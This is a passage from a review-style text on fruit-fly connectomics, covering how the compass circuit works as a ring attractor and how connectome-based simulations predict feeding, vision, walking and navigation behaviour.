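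Stimulation can also test a specific prediction from the wiring. Kyllmann and Keesey describe a study that listed every synapse onto the axons of the 1,314 descending neurons in a map of the male's nerve cord. Eight ascending neurons, called AN08B098, contacted the giant fibres, which trigger the fly's escape. Activating the eight neurons with light made the giant fibres more excitable. This is much stronger evidence of cause than a resting correlation, but the prediction came from one set of contacts, not from a module.

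The fly's brain is larger than the worm's, which makes causes harder to infer from recordings alone. Kinger and colleagues developed a statistical method that estimates how one neuron's activity affects another's later activity. They applied it to 21 worm recordings, each of which captured a different subset of neurons. If a neuron missing from the recordings drives two recorded ones, the method can wrongly infer that one affects the other. They argue that the problem is limited in the worm because researchers can reliably identify 189 neurons in the head and 42 in the tail, out of 302 in total. In a fly recording, the share of neurons that researchers cannot identify would usually be much larger.

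Some of the fly's visual types have hundreds of cells, so researchers can average over cells of one type without mixing types that have different connections. Stimulating each of Matsliah and colleagues' 227 optic-lobe types while recording from all the others would cover 227 × 226 = 51,302 pairs, about twice as many as in the worm study. Researchers could then partition both the wiring and the signals into modules of cell types and compare the partitions directly, because both would have the same nodes.

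## The fly's compass: a mechanism read from the wiring

A fly keeps track of which way it is facing, even in the dark, and researchers can explain in some detail how its neurons do this. The circuit is in the central complex, a region of about 3,000 neurons in the middle of the brain. The researchers' explanation is probably the best example in the adult fly of one that meets the standard of mechanism, and it does not use modules. But theorists had proposed the mechanism decades before anyone traced the synapses, so the wiring diagram mostly confirmed and corrected their idea.

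### Ring attractors

Rats have neurons called head-direction cells, each most active when the animal's head points in a particular direction. The cells keep working in the dark, so the brain must update them from the animal's own movements. In the mid-1990s William Skaggs and colleagues, and Kechen Zhang, proposed that a type of network called a ring attractor could do this.

The models place the cells in a circle, ordered by the direction each one prefers. Cells excite others with similar preferences and inhibit those with different ones. Activity then gathers in a single patch, called a bump, whose position on the circle represents the animal's heading. The bump stays in place when the input stops, because its neurons keep exciting each other. To move it, the models add two more sets of cells. Both receive the bump's activity and send it back slightly displaced, one clockwise and the other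 counterclockwise. When the animal turns, one set becomes more active than the other and pulls the bump around the circle.

The cells need not lie in a circle, which is only a way of drawing their connections. Turner-Evans, Jensen and colleagues (2020), in *The neuroanatomical ultrastructure and function of a biological ring attractor*, explain that head-direction cells in mammals are scattered over many regions and not yet well sorted into types. This made it very hard to check the proposed wiring.

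### A bump in the fly's brain

In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found a bump of this kind in flies walking with their heads held still under a microscope. The neurons they imaged, called E-PG or compass neurons, have their main input branches in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped part of the central complex. Each neuron fills one wedge, about a sixteenth of the circle. A single bump of calcium activity moved round the doughnut as the fly turned, both in darkness and when the fly could see its surroundings. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021) points out that because these neurons physically form a ring, they can be compared quantitatively with the models.

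The compass neurons could still have been copying a heading signal from somewhere else. In 2017 Kim and colleagues tested the ring by using a laser to create a second bump. According to the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017), the new bump replaced the old one, as expected if the neurons compete. The same laser power was enough whether the new bump was 90 or 180 degrees from the old one, which suggests that every part of the ring inhibits every other part about equally.

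Turner-Evans and colleagues (2020) then gave the compass neurons a protein that stops them from releasing transmitter when the fly is warm. In cool flies, one bump followed the fly's heading. In warm flies, the bump disappeared, and activity rose around the whole doughnut whenever the fly turned. The protein blocks the neurons' outputs but not their inputs, so neurons that only copied a signal would have kept their bump.

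### How a turn moves the bump

The cells that move the bump are called P-EN neurons, or shifter neurons. Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, worked out a likely mechanism from the shapes of the cells:

1. Each compass neuron receives input in one wedge of the ellipsoid body and sends output to one compartment of the protocerebral bridge, a structure shaped like a handlebar. Some go to the left half of the bridge and others to the right, so one bump in the doughnut becomes two in the bridge.
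2. The shifter neurons pick up these bumps in the bridge and send them back to the ellipsoid body, one place over. Shifters from the left half of the bridge are displaced clockwise, and those from the right half counterclockwise.
3. When the fly turns left, the left shifters become more active than the right ones. They excite the compass neurons just clockwise of the bump, and the bump moves clockwise.

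The bump turns the opposite way to the fly, much as a compass needle seems to turn when its case rotates.

The team checked each step in living flies. In ten flies walking in the dark, the difference in activity between the left and right shifters had an average correlation of 0.65 with turning speed. Twelve individually recorded shifters fired an average of 5.6 more spikes per second during fast turns in their preferred direction than during fast turns the other way. The spikes came about 0.12 seconds after the peak of a turn, so the neurons were probably responding to turns rather than commanding them.

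The mechanism also predicts that the shifter bump will run ahead of the compass bump in the ellipsoid body during a turn. It did, by about 21 degrees in the fastest turns and under 3 degrees in slow ones. The size of the lead is uncertain, because when the team swapped the two coloured calcium indicators between the cell types, the lead in fast turns was only about 7 degrees and did not grow significantly with speed.

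Two results did not fit the simple account. In the bridge, the shifter bump trailed the compass bump by up to one compartment. Activating the shifters with light reliably excited the compass neurons, but weakly activating the compass neurons sometimes excited the shifters, sometimes inhibited them and sometimes did nothing. The team suspected that other neurons, some of them inhibitory, were involved. Their simulation held a stable bump only when compass neurons also inhibited the shifters broadly.

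The 2020 electron-microscope reconstruction confirmed the central loop. Compass neurons make direct synapses onto shifters in the bridge, and the shifters connect most strongly to compass neurons in the neighbouring wedges. Both cell types express the genes for releasing acetylcholine, so the loop is probably excitatory.

### Inhibition, landmarks and memory

Turner-Evans and colleagues expected a cell type called Δ7 to limit the compass to one bump. A Δ7 neuron receives input from compass neurons across much of the bridge and sends output to compass neurons in a compartment away from that input. The bump of Δ7 activity was directly opposite the compass bump, where inhibition would be most useful. But when the team blocked the Δ7 neurons' output, the compass still had one bump of normal width, although the bump moved erratically and no longer tracked heading reliably. Some other source of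 inhibition, which they could not identify, must limit the compass to one bump. That source might also explain why the laser experiment found nearly uniform inhibition although the Δ7 neurons mostly act on the far side of the ring.

A compass that relies only on the fly's own movements builds up errors, so it also needs landmarks. Landmark signals come through ring neurons, inhibitory cells whose branches spread round the doughnut. In most models, their synapses onto compass neurons change with experience. Suppose a fly sees a bright stripe while the bump is in wedge 3. The ring neurons that respond to the stripe then form weaker connections to the compass neurons in wedge 3, while their connections to the other wedges stay strong. When the fly next sees the stripe in the same place, those ring neurons inhibit every wedge except 3, and the bump settles there.

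The team found the connections but not the learned pattern, since a ring neuron made about the same number of synapses in each wedge they traced. The pattern may lie in the strengths of the synapses or in wedges outside the reconstruction. Neural activity did give indirect support for the pattern, and blocking the neurons that supply the ring neurons with visual signals made the compass as inaccurate as it is in darkness.

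The reconstruction also revealed a longer excitatory loop, from the compass neurons to cells called P-EG, then to P-EN2, and back. Researchers had thought P-EG neurons might excite the compass neurons directly. Silencing the P-EN2 neurons nearly eliminated the bump in the dark, but the bump reappeared and followed the fly's turns when a stripe was visible. The fly therefore seems to need this loop to remember its heading, although visual input can produce a bump without it.

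A normal fly walking in front of a single stripe picks an angle to the stripe and tends to keep it from one trial to the next. Different flies pick different angles. When the team blocked the output of the compass neurons, the Δ7 neurons or the neurons that supply visual input, every fly kept the stripe in front of it. The flies could still steer by the stripe, but they could no longer hold a heading of their own.

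The 2020 study traced only selected neurons and could identify the partners at about 60% of their inputs. Hulse and colleagues (2021), in *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, used the hemibrain to map the whole region. The main connections were consistent all the way round the ellipsoid body. The bridge, unlike the ellipsoid body, has two ends, where the ring of connections could break. Two small cell types branch only near these ends and may close the gap. The map left out neuropeptide signals, which are common in the central complex.

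### One turn on an eight-place ring

A small model shows how the displaced connections move the bump. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, use this equation for a ring of $N$ neurons:

$$\tau\frac{dh_j}{dt}=-h_j+\frac{1}{N}\sum_k\left[J_I+J_E\cos(\theta_j-\theta_k)+v\sin(\theta_j-\theta_k)\right]r_k+c.$$

Here $h_j$ is the total input to neuron $j$, and its activity $r_j$ equals $h_j$ when $h_j$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The angle $\theta_j$ is the neuron's position on the ring, measured clockwise, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the neuron responds. Because $J_I$ is negative, every neuron inhibits every other. The cosine term makes neighbours excite each other, $v$ is the turning signal, and $c$ is a constant input to all the neurons.

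The sine term does the work of the shifters. If one set of shifters returns the bump displaced clockwise by an angle $\delta$ and the other returns it displaced counterclockwise by the same angle, the difference between them is

$$\cos(x-\delta)-\cos(x+\delta)=2\sin\delta\,\sin x,$$

where $x$ is the angle between the sending and receiving compass neurons. This adds input on the clockwise side of the bump and removes it on the other side. If the displacement $\delta$ were 0, the two sets would cancel exactly, and no turning signal could move the bump.

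Suppose there are eight neurons, numbered 0 to 7 clockwise and 45 degrees apart, with $J_E=4$, $J_I=-8$, $c=2.41$ and $\tau=0.1$ seconds. The bump is centered on neuron 0, which has activity 1. Neurons 1 and 7 have activity 0.71, and the rest are silent. The cosine term gives neuron 0 an input of $\frac{4}{8}(1+2\times0.71\times0.71)\approx1$, just enough to keep its activity at 1. The total activity is 2.41, so the general inhibition is −2.41 and cancels the constant input. If the bump grew, the inhibition would exceed the constant input and shrink the bump again. Neuron 4, on the far side, receives an input of −1 and stays silent.

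The fly then turns left by 45 degrees in half a second, and the left shifters become more active, which corresponds to $v=0.66$. At the start of the turn, the input to neuron 1 rises by 0.12 and the input to neuron 7 falls by the same amount.

| | Neuron 7 | Neuron 0 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neurons 3–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the turn | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway through | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0 |
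| Settled after the turn | 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0 |

When the turn ends, $v$ returns to 0 and the bump stays at place 1. A right turn of the same size would bring it back.

This works only because of the value chosen for $J_E$. Noorman and colleagues prove that a ring of $N$ neurons has $N-3$ values of $J_E$ that let the bump rest at any angle, and 4 is one of the five for a ring of eight. If $J_E$ is 1% higher, a bump that starts near the midpoint between two neurons drifts away from it. Its distance from the midpoint grows about 2.7-fold every ten seconds, until the bump comes to rest on one of the eight neurons.

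Researchers had therefore expected the activity bump in a compass as small as the fly's to settle at preferred positions. Noorman and colleagues looked for such positions in flies walking in the dark and found none. In several flies the bump tracked turns closely, and it sometimes stayed in place for several seconds while the fly stood still.

### What modules miss in the ring

Suppose we ignore the shifters and join each of the eight neurons only to its two neighbours. The best partition by modularity has arcs of three, three and two neurons. Five of the eight edges lie inside modules, so

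$$Q=\frac{5}{8}-\frac{6^2+6^2+4^2}{4\times8^2}=0.281.$$

Eight partitions reach this score, one for each position of the two-neuron arc. Their boundaries are arbitrary, because no place on the ring is special. A consensus of the eight doesn't favour any one place for a boundary either, because each pair of neighbours shares a module in five of them.

Adding the shifters makes the problem clearer. Let each of the eight places have one compass neuron, one left shifter and one right shifter. The compass neuron contacts both shifters at its own place. One shifter contacts the compass neuron one place clockwise, and the other contacts the compass neuron one place counterclockwise. This graph has 32 connections, and its best partition has four modules with a $Q$ of 0.5. If both shifters instead contacted the compass neuron at their own place, the graph would split into eight separate groups and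 $Q$ would rise to 0.875, even though the shifters could no longer move activity from place to place.

Reversing both offsets would leave the score unchanged, because the graph would be the same with the two kinds of shifter swapped. But the compass would run backwards, since left turns would still activate the left shifters. Sorting neurons into cell types doesn't reveal the offset either, because both sets of shifters belong to the same type. A diagram of types shows only that compass neurons and shifters excite each other.

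A partition of the whole brain might still help researchers find a circuit like this by putting most of its neurons in one module, though Therianos's clustering largely failed to recover the larva's central complex.

A method designed to look for order can recover the order of the compass neurons from their wiring. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, by Yad and Nabila, compared the connections of every pair of compass neurons and placed neurons with similar connections close together on a plane. Each neuron's angle on the plane gave its place on the compass. In the two flies with independent anatomical labels, these places agreed with the labels at 0.99 or higher on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with at most 0.55 for shuffled labels. Yad and Nabila knew in advance that they were looking for a circle. A talk abstract in the Kavli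 Neuroscience Symposium's *Presenter Catalog* (2026) describes a more general algorithm that searches for connection patterns that repeat when shifted or rotated. It found many in the adult fly's brain, including new candidates for heading circuits that still need to be tested in flies.

### How much the wiring determines

Real wiring is less regular than the equation, and a connectome lacks some quantities that a model needs, such as synaptic strengths. *From Synapses to Dynamics* (Duan, Dong and Fiete, 2025) tested whether the measured connections still produce a compass. The team kept the connectome's raw synapse counts and estimated the missing quantities for each cell type, not for each neuron. The fitted model held a heading and updated it accurately over a range of turning speeds, although the wiring departed noticeably from a symmetrical ring. This is good evidence that the wiring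 can support the mechanism, but weaker evidence that someone could have discovered the mechanism this way, because the team chose a circuit whose function they already knew.

Liu (2026) adds in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* that the real arrangement holds a bump better than scrambled ones under every method of comparison tried. Yad and Nabila's results on the exact synapse counts are less encouraging. They compared nine versions of the compass wiring, one from each of four flies and five made by reprocessing the data from three of those flies. Their measure compares how each pathway's synapses are spread over the angles between sending and receiving neurons, so it detects changes in the offset. It is 0 when two versions are identical and 1 when their angles don't overlap.

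The measured compass wiring of different flies was 0.108 to 0.212 apart. Switching only the program that detects synapses, with the same fly and the same images, changed the measured wiring by 0.084 to 0.090. Only one pair of flies was reconstructed with the same family of methods, so some of the distance between flies probably also comes from the methods. A difference between two published compass circuits therefore does not show that the two flies had different brains.

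Yad and Nabila also trained simulated networks on the wiring of each fly to remember a heading after a cue. Of 40 networks, 36 learned the task, with errors of 0.3 to 1.6 degrees. But changing all the connection strengths by 1% raised the errors to between 10 and 28 degrees. Networks moved to another fly's wiring did no better than chance, which gives an error of 90 degrees. Training with random noise made the networks more robust but less accurate. They then moved noise-trained networks between wirings and readjusted about 30 numbers, one for each cell type.

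| Difference between the two wirings | Median error before adjusting | Median error after adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| Same fly, different rule for keeping weak connections | 45° | 8° |
| Same fly, different program for detecting synapses | 83° | 61° |
| Different flies | 88° | 57° |

These results are better evidence about the models than about flies. A living compass could hardly depend on synapses that stay constant to within 1%, and the fly's is imperfect. In 40-second measurements from 15 flies, the mismatch between bump and heading grew about eight times faster in darkness than with a bright cue. A compass that drifts slowly and uses vision to correct itself does not need such precise tuning. Yad and Nabila trained their networks only to hold a heading, with no turning signal and no visual correction after the cue, so training did not favor a sturdier solution.

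The results also don't undermine the mechanism. In a 2024 analysis cited by Yad and Nabila, Biswas and colleagues mapped the wiring of each of the four flies onto an exact ring attractor by rescaling only a few cell types. The shared plan of loops, offsets and inhibition therefore seems more reliable than any particular set of synapse counts.

### Why the compass was a favourable case

The compass had several advantages over most circuits, including an unusually specific theory. Before anyone had seen the circuit's synapses, models predicted a class of cells that respond to both heading and turning and connect back to the compass neurons one position over. Researchers could check the wiring against these predictions and notice where it differed, as with the P-EG neurons, which turned out not to contact the compass neurons directly.

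The anatomy helped almost as much. Because the bump moves round a physical ring, researchers can read the fly's heading from it with a microscope, and the offset between compass neurons and shifters is visible in the shapes of single cells. Mammalian head-direction cells have no such layout. Researchers also had a catalogue of the fly's cell types and genetic tools for targeting each one, so they could image, activate or silence the neurons that mattered in the theory. Heading is also a single number, which an experimenter can measure from the rotation of a ball.

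Even so, the account is incomplete. Nobody has identified all the inhibition in the circuit, and *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* notes that the circuit may also help track the fly's position in two dimensions. If so, a simple ring would not describe everything it does.

Function is harder to infer from wiring in the fan-shaped body, which lies next to the ellipsoid body. Its neurons are also arranged in ordered columns, and some cell types send the bump to columns displaced by a fixed amount. Hulse and colleagues proposed from these patterns that the region combines directions as vectors, which would let a fly compare its current heading with the direction it wants to go. They also drew on existing models and earlier recordings, but their proposal covers dozens of cell types whose activity nobody had yet recorded.

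## Simulating the fly's behaviour from its wiring

Most of the fly's brain has no existing theory like the one that explained the compass, but researchers can still simulate it. They give every neuron in the wiring diagram a few simple rules, activate some sensory cells in the simulation and see which other cells respond. Experimenters can then test the predictions by activating or silencing the same cells in a living fly. Some of the most successful predictions from any connectome have come from such simulations, which have made almost no use of modules.

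### From synapse counts to spikes

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from Dorkenwald and colleagues' map. Each neuron in the model is a single point with a voltage $v$. Without input, the voltage drifts back to a resting value of −52 millivolts (mV). If it passes −45 mV, the neuron fires a spike and the voltage returns to rest. The equations are

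$$T\frac{dv}{dt}=g-(v-v_{\text{rest}}),\qquad \tau\frac{dg}{dt}=-g,$$

where $g$ is the input from other neurons, $T$ (20 milliseconds) sets how quickly the voltage responds and $\tau$ (5 milliseconds) sets how quickly the input fades. Shortly after a neuron fires, $g$ in each of its partners jumps by 0.275 mV for every synapse between them. The jump is upwards if the sending neuron is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory.

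Solving the equations shows that one spike raises a resting partner's voltage by at most 0.16 times the jump in $g$. A connection of five synapses therefore adds about 0.2 mV, and a single spike can make the partner fire only if the connection has at least 162 synapses. Most connections have far fewer, so neurons in the model usually fire only when many inputs arrive close together.

The wiring diagram supplies the synapse counts, but Kyllmann and Keesey point out that a simulation has to get what the connectome omits from elsewhere. Shiu and colleagues took the sign of each connection from predicted transmitters and assumed that glutamate inhibits. They took voltages and time constants from earlier models and recordings, and used the same values for every neuron. They also assumed that a neuron is silent until it receives input. The only free parameter left was the effect of a single synapse,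 which they set at 0.275 mV so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second would drive a feeding motor neuron, MN9, at about 80% of its maximum rate.

### Predicting feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through, and the motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment. Earlier experiments had found ten cell types that respond to sugar and trigger this movement. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight could activate MN9. Five of the ten types are necessary for a fly to extend its proboscis to sugar. Silencing three of those five in the model cut MN9's firing by more than a fifth.

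The team then ran a less selective test on 106 cell types from the fly's feeding region, activating each type in living flies with light and comparing the result with the model. The model predicted that 11 types could activate MN9, and 10 of them did lift the proboscis. Of the other 95, only four did. That makes 95% of the predictions correct, but predicting no effect for every type would have scored 87%, because only 14 types moved the proboscis. The 10 correct predictions out of 11 are better evidence for the model. Across all 164 predictions that the team could check, 91% were correct. Excluding this screen, 84% were.

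Two predictions could not have come from a list of direct connections. Researchers had thought that taste neurons with a receptor called Ir94e attract flies to food. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, though not enough to stop its response to strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both results. The second prediction involved two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna that both contact a grooming neuron called aBN1, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. Only the first group activated aBN1 in the model, and recordings from flies agreed. The second group also excites three probably inhibitory neurons that contact aBN1, and silencing those three in the model allowed the second group to activate aBN1. Nobody had yet tried this in a fly.

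The model's failures mostly come from its assumptions. A cell type called Phantom triggers feeding in flies but not in the model, probably because it works by inhibiting an inhibitory neuron, which has no effect when the model's neurons start out silent. Another cell type, Usnea, probably depends on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. Changing the strength of a synapse by 30% either way left accuracy at 85% or more. But making glutamate excitatory in the model stopped bitter taste and the Ir94e neurons from inhibiting feeding.

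### Training the visual system to see motion

Instead of guessing the unknown quantities, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, found them by training a model. It has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, connected only where the wiring diagram has connections. Neurons of the same type share a resting voltage and a time constant, and each connection from one type to another has its own strength per synapse, which leaves 734 unknown numbers. The team adjusted these until the network could estimate motion in film clips, without training it on any recordings from flies.

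They trained 50 such models and compared the ten best with results from 26 experimental studies. One test was whether the models predicted if each cell type responds more strongly to light turning on or off. The median across the models was right for all 32 types whose response is known, and the best model was right for 30. The models also reproduced the fly's best-known motion detectors, T4 cells for bright edges and T5 cells for dark ones.

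Training may have contributed little to the 32 correct preferences. Models with the real wiring and random values for the 734 numbers also predicted on and off preferences accurately, although they predicted responses to the direction of motion poorly. Predicting both accurately required training as well as detailed wiring. Models that used only the connections between types, and not between individual cells, predicted activity poorly.

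### Same wiring, different activity

The same wiring diagram can fit more than one pattern of activity. Suppose two neurons excite each other through ten synapses in each direction. If each synapse passes on 9% of the sender's activity, a signal shrinks by a tenth at each crossing, and 12% of it is left after twenty crossings. If each synapse passes on 11%, the signal grows by a tenth at each crossing and is almost seven times as large after twenty.

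Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, used pairs of simulated networks to study whether wiring determines neural activity. A "teacher" network represents the real nervous system. A "student" network has the same wiring but different cell properties, and the researchers train it to reproduce the teacher's activity. Beiran reports in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* that the wiring is often not enough to determine the activity, even when the network has to perform a particular task. Adding recordings from a small subset of the neurons can be enough.

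Lappalainen and colleagues had the same problem with their 50 models, which split into three groups according to how one motion detector, T4c, responded. T4c preferred upward motion in one group, as it does in real flies, preferred downward motion in another, and had no preference in the third. The groups' average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so performance alone barely distinguishes the right mechanism from its reverse. Keeping only the models with the right T4c preference also gave the right on and off preferences for two of T4c's input types, Mi4 and Mi9.

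Neurons' activity is easier to predict from a wiring diagram when the wiring is sparse. In artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits, Lappalainen and colleagues compared each original network with a copy that had the same connections but learned their strengths from scratch. The activity of individual neurons in the two networks typically had a correlation of 0.85 when 10% of possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80% did. But signals in those networks ran in only one direction. Loops like the one between the two neurons above are common in the fly's brain, so sparse wiring may help less there than these results suggest.

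### An untrained nervous system in a simulated body

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (October 2026), Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues simulated the fly's brain and nerve cord from Bates and colleagues' map, using Shiu and colleagues' settings and no training. They first tested 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour against success criteria written in advance. Seven passed, including pathways for taste, escape, steering and grooming. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2% of its target's input, counting input through relay neurons.

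Some of the failures have clear causes. The giant fibre, which triggers escape, did not activate its motor neuron because the map lacks the gap junctions that join the two in a real fly. Sugar-sensing neurons did not activate MN9 at 100 spikes per second, the rate at which Shiu and colleagues had set their free parameter. This map comes from a different fly than theirs, and its software detected far fewer synapses for some cell types, so a setting that suits one reconstruction may not suit the other.

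The team then connected the network to a simulated body through two hand-written rules, one for the senses and one for the legs. In nine arenas with walls, the simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources. When the team rewired the connections but kept each neuron's signs and number of partners, it reached 18%, compared with about 7% for a random walk.

This is weaker evidence about navigation than it looks, because a hand-written rule computes the turns. The rule compares the smell on the left and right, then scales the turn by the balance between the mushroom body's output neurons for approach and those for avoidance. The wiring only has to supply a positive balance. In a simpler arena with three sources, the rewired fly reached an average of 0.1 sources, but 2.55 when the team held the balance near its normal value. The comparison therefore mostly measures whether smell signals still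 reach the mushroom body's output. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that the connectome computes the turn.

The simulated fly could also learn to avoid an odour when the team let the output synapses of Kenyon cells weaken. At first it learned even when the odour was absent, because about two thirds of the Kenyon cells were always active. In real flies, 5% to 10% of these cells respond to an odour. The learning depended on the odour only after the team cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value.

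### Rhythm and coordination in walking

In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (September 2026), Guan, Zhao and colleagues asked which features of walking need the real wiring. They simulated about 10,000 leg-related neurons from the nerve cords of two males, using synapse counts as fixed connection strengths. They activated only the two DNg100 neurons, which make a fly walk forwards, and read the output from the leg motor neurons.

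Rewired networks often produced rhythm as well as the real ones did. Of 30 rewired versions of one male's network, 9 were at least as rhythmic as the real one, as were 14 of 30 for the other male. But no rewired network coordinated opposing muscles as well as the real one. The team scored coordination by how strongly the motor neurons that straighten a joint alternate with those that bend it, averaged over 20 pairs of muscle groups. A score of 1 means perfect alternation, and a negative score means that the opposing muscles tend to be active together. The real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17, and none of their rewired versions scored above 0.15 and 0.08, respectively.

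The likely reason is a pattern that the physiologist Charles Sherrington described more than a century ago, in which a neuron that excites one muscle also inhibits its opponent, usually through a second neuron. Both males' wiring had this pattern, but none of the rewired networks did. When the team swapped inputs between the opposing motor neurons of the same joint, the average score fell below zero. Swapping inputs among motor neurons that move a joint the same way kept 81% to 96% of the score. This is probably the clearest case in these simulations of a control identifying which part of the wiring matters.

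### Fly wiring trained on other tasks

Two other studies used the fly's wiring as a framework and trained the rest. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a network with the adult brain's connections to control a simulated body that walks and flies. Their control network had the same number of connections per neuron but ignored synapse counts, which could have put it at a disadvantage. However, the real wiring still did better without its own synapse counts. Jin and colleagues also treated glutamate as excitatory, whereas Shiu and colleagues treated it as inhibitory. The trained parts of a network can compensate for a wrong choice here, so good walking does not show that the choice was right.

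In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) built networks from the male fly's 25.6 million connections and trained a new strength for each one. Separate networks learned to add numbers with totals up to 100 and to match simple English sentences to sequences of touches on the fly's legs. The real wiring did better at both tasks than rewired versions. Flies do neither, so the result is about what makes a network good for learning and has little bearing on fly behaviour.

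The controls in these studies differ in what they scramble, and also in whether the scrambled network got its own settings.

| Study | Test | Control wiring | Real | Control | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiu and colleagues | Runs in which sugar activates MN9 | Shuffled connection strengths | 100% | 1% | Chosen for the real wiring |
| Minnick and colleagues | Odour sources reached | Same signs and number of connections per neuron | 95% | 18% | Shiu and colleagues' settings for both |
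| Guan and colleagues | Coordination score, first male | Best of 40 rewired networks | 0.31 | 0.15 | Chosen separately |
| Guan and colleagues | Coordination score, second male | Best of 30 rewired networks | 0.17 | 0.08 | Chosen separately |
| Jin and colleagues | Angle error in the hardest turn (lower is better) | Same number of connections per neuron | 8.3° | 13.6° | Trained separately |
| Cho and colleagues | Correct sums | Same number of connections per neuron | 92.8% | 67.9% | Trained separately |
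| Cho and colleagues | Sentences matched to touches (chance is 16.7%) | Same number of connections per neuron | 61.6% | 44.2% | Trained separately |

### How tuning can favour the real wiring

The last column matters because of a selection effect. Suppose two wirings are equally good, and each works at a random half of all possible settings. A researcher who keeps only the settings at which the first wiring works will find that it succeeds every time and the second only half the time. Liu measured how much this affects conclusions about the fly by comparing real and scrambled wiring in three ways:

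- *Shared tuning:* choose settings that make the real wiring work, then use them for the scrambled wiring too.
- *Separate tuning:* find the best settings for each wiring.
- *Constrained tuning:* do the same, but allow only settings that fit independent measurements from flies.

Liu's main test used a model of the mushroom body that learns whether each of 60 odours is good or bad. The model's score is the share of odours it still gets right at the end. The table shows how much higher it scored with the real wiring than with the scrambled wiring.

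| Feature scrambled | Shared tuning | Separate tuning | Constrained tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of reward and punishment dopamine neurons | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Which Kenyon cells contact which output neurons | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

The separate dopamine pathways help under all three methods, but the Kenyon cells' output wiring helps or hurts depending on the method. The difference comes from one unmeasured quantity, the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to the α′β′ subtype. This subtype makes up 17.7% of all Kenyon cells and is the most excitable, so its share of the active cells should be higher than that. But the model with real wiring learned well mainly when the share was small, so tuning the model until it worked selected settings that real flies probably don't have.

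Published imaging suggests that α′β′ cells make up about 44% of active Kenyon cells. Near that value, the model with the fly's real wiring learned adequately at only 1 of 120 settings. Real flies do learn, so the model must be missing something or reading the α′β′ cells' output wrongly. Its poor performance therefore doesn't show that the fly's wiring is worse than a scrambled one.

For the compass, Liu could use only the first two methods, because no independent data constrained the settings. The main result is secure. The real circuit held a bump at 42% of the settings, and circuits with all their connections rewired held one at none of 400. The size of smaller effects is less certain. Shuffling only the outputs of the Δ7 neurons lowered a memory score (maximum 1) by 0.42 when the shuffled circuit inherited the real one's settings, but by only about 0.13 when it had its own. Even when both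 circuits were shuffled, the one labelled "real" had an advantage of 0.18 if the other inherited its settings.

Liu also rotated every connection pattern in Lappalainen and colleagues' trained visual system by 180 degrees. The rotated network can do the task almost as well as the original, because it handles a rotated film just as the original handles the upright one. With the settings trained for the real wiring, however, it had an error of 7.01, compared with 5.74 for a network with scrambled connection patterns and 5.25 for the real one. Answering "no motion" every time gives an error of 5.77. Retraining for 20,000 steps narrowed the gap, but the rotated network still did worse than the scrambled one.

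These results are a reason to discount the two largest advantages in the first table, because both controls used settings chosen for the real wiring. In Minnick and colleagues' rewired network, only 2% of mushroom body neurons were active, compared with 77% in the network with real wiring. Stronger synapses might have made more of the rewired network's neurons active. Guan and colleagues' comparison is more convincing because every network went through the same search of 132 settings.

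### What modules do in these simulations

None of these models uses modules found by an algorithm. Their units are single neurons, though in some, such as Lappalainen and colleagues' model, neurons of the same type share settings. When Lappalainen and colleagues merged the four subtypes of T4 into one type, and did the same for T5, the predictions were as good as before. But when they merged all the types into three classes (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed), the model did about as badly as one with random settings.

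Two of the studies include larger groups, but researchers took them from anatomy. When Minnick and colleagues removed the mushroom body from their simulated fly, it still walked normally but reached hardly any odour sources. A random lesion of the same size did much less harm. A functional module ought to pass a test like this, but the result follows almost directly from the steering rule, which uses the mushroom body's output.

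Guan and colleagues came closer to testing groups of neurons. Some of their rewired networks preserved the number of connections between blocks of neurons, where a block was one leg's neurons, one hemilineage or a combination of the two. Almost the same test still needs to be done on the worm's modules. In the second male, the typical network that preserved hemilineage blocks scored about 0.04 for coordination, compared with 0.17 for the real wiring. The number of connections between blocks is therefore not enough to produce the alternation. Other groupings remain untested, and networks that preserved modules found by an algorithm might score higher.

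Simulations can also define groups of neurons by how their activity behaves. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* describes small sets of neurons called eigencircuits, which come from a calculation related to the eigenvectors in the spectral algorithm. In the model, stimulating one eigencircuit has little effect on neurons outside it. This independence is much closer to what people mean by a working part than dense wiring is, but only experiments on flies can show whether it exists in the brain. The paper also says it is unclear under what dynamics clusters found in the hemibrain's wiring would compute separately.

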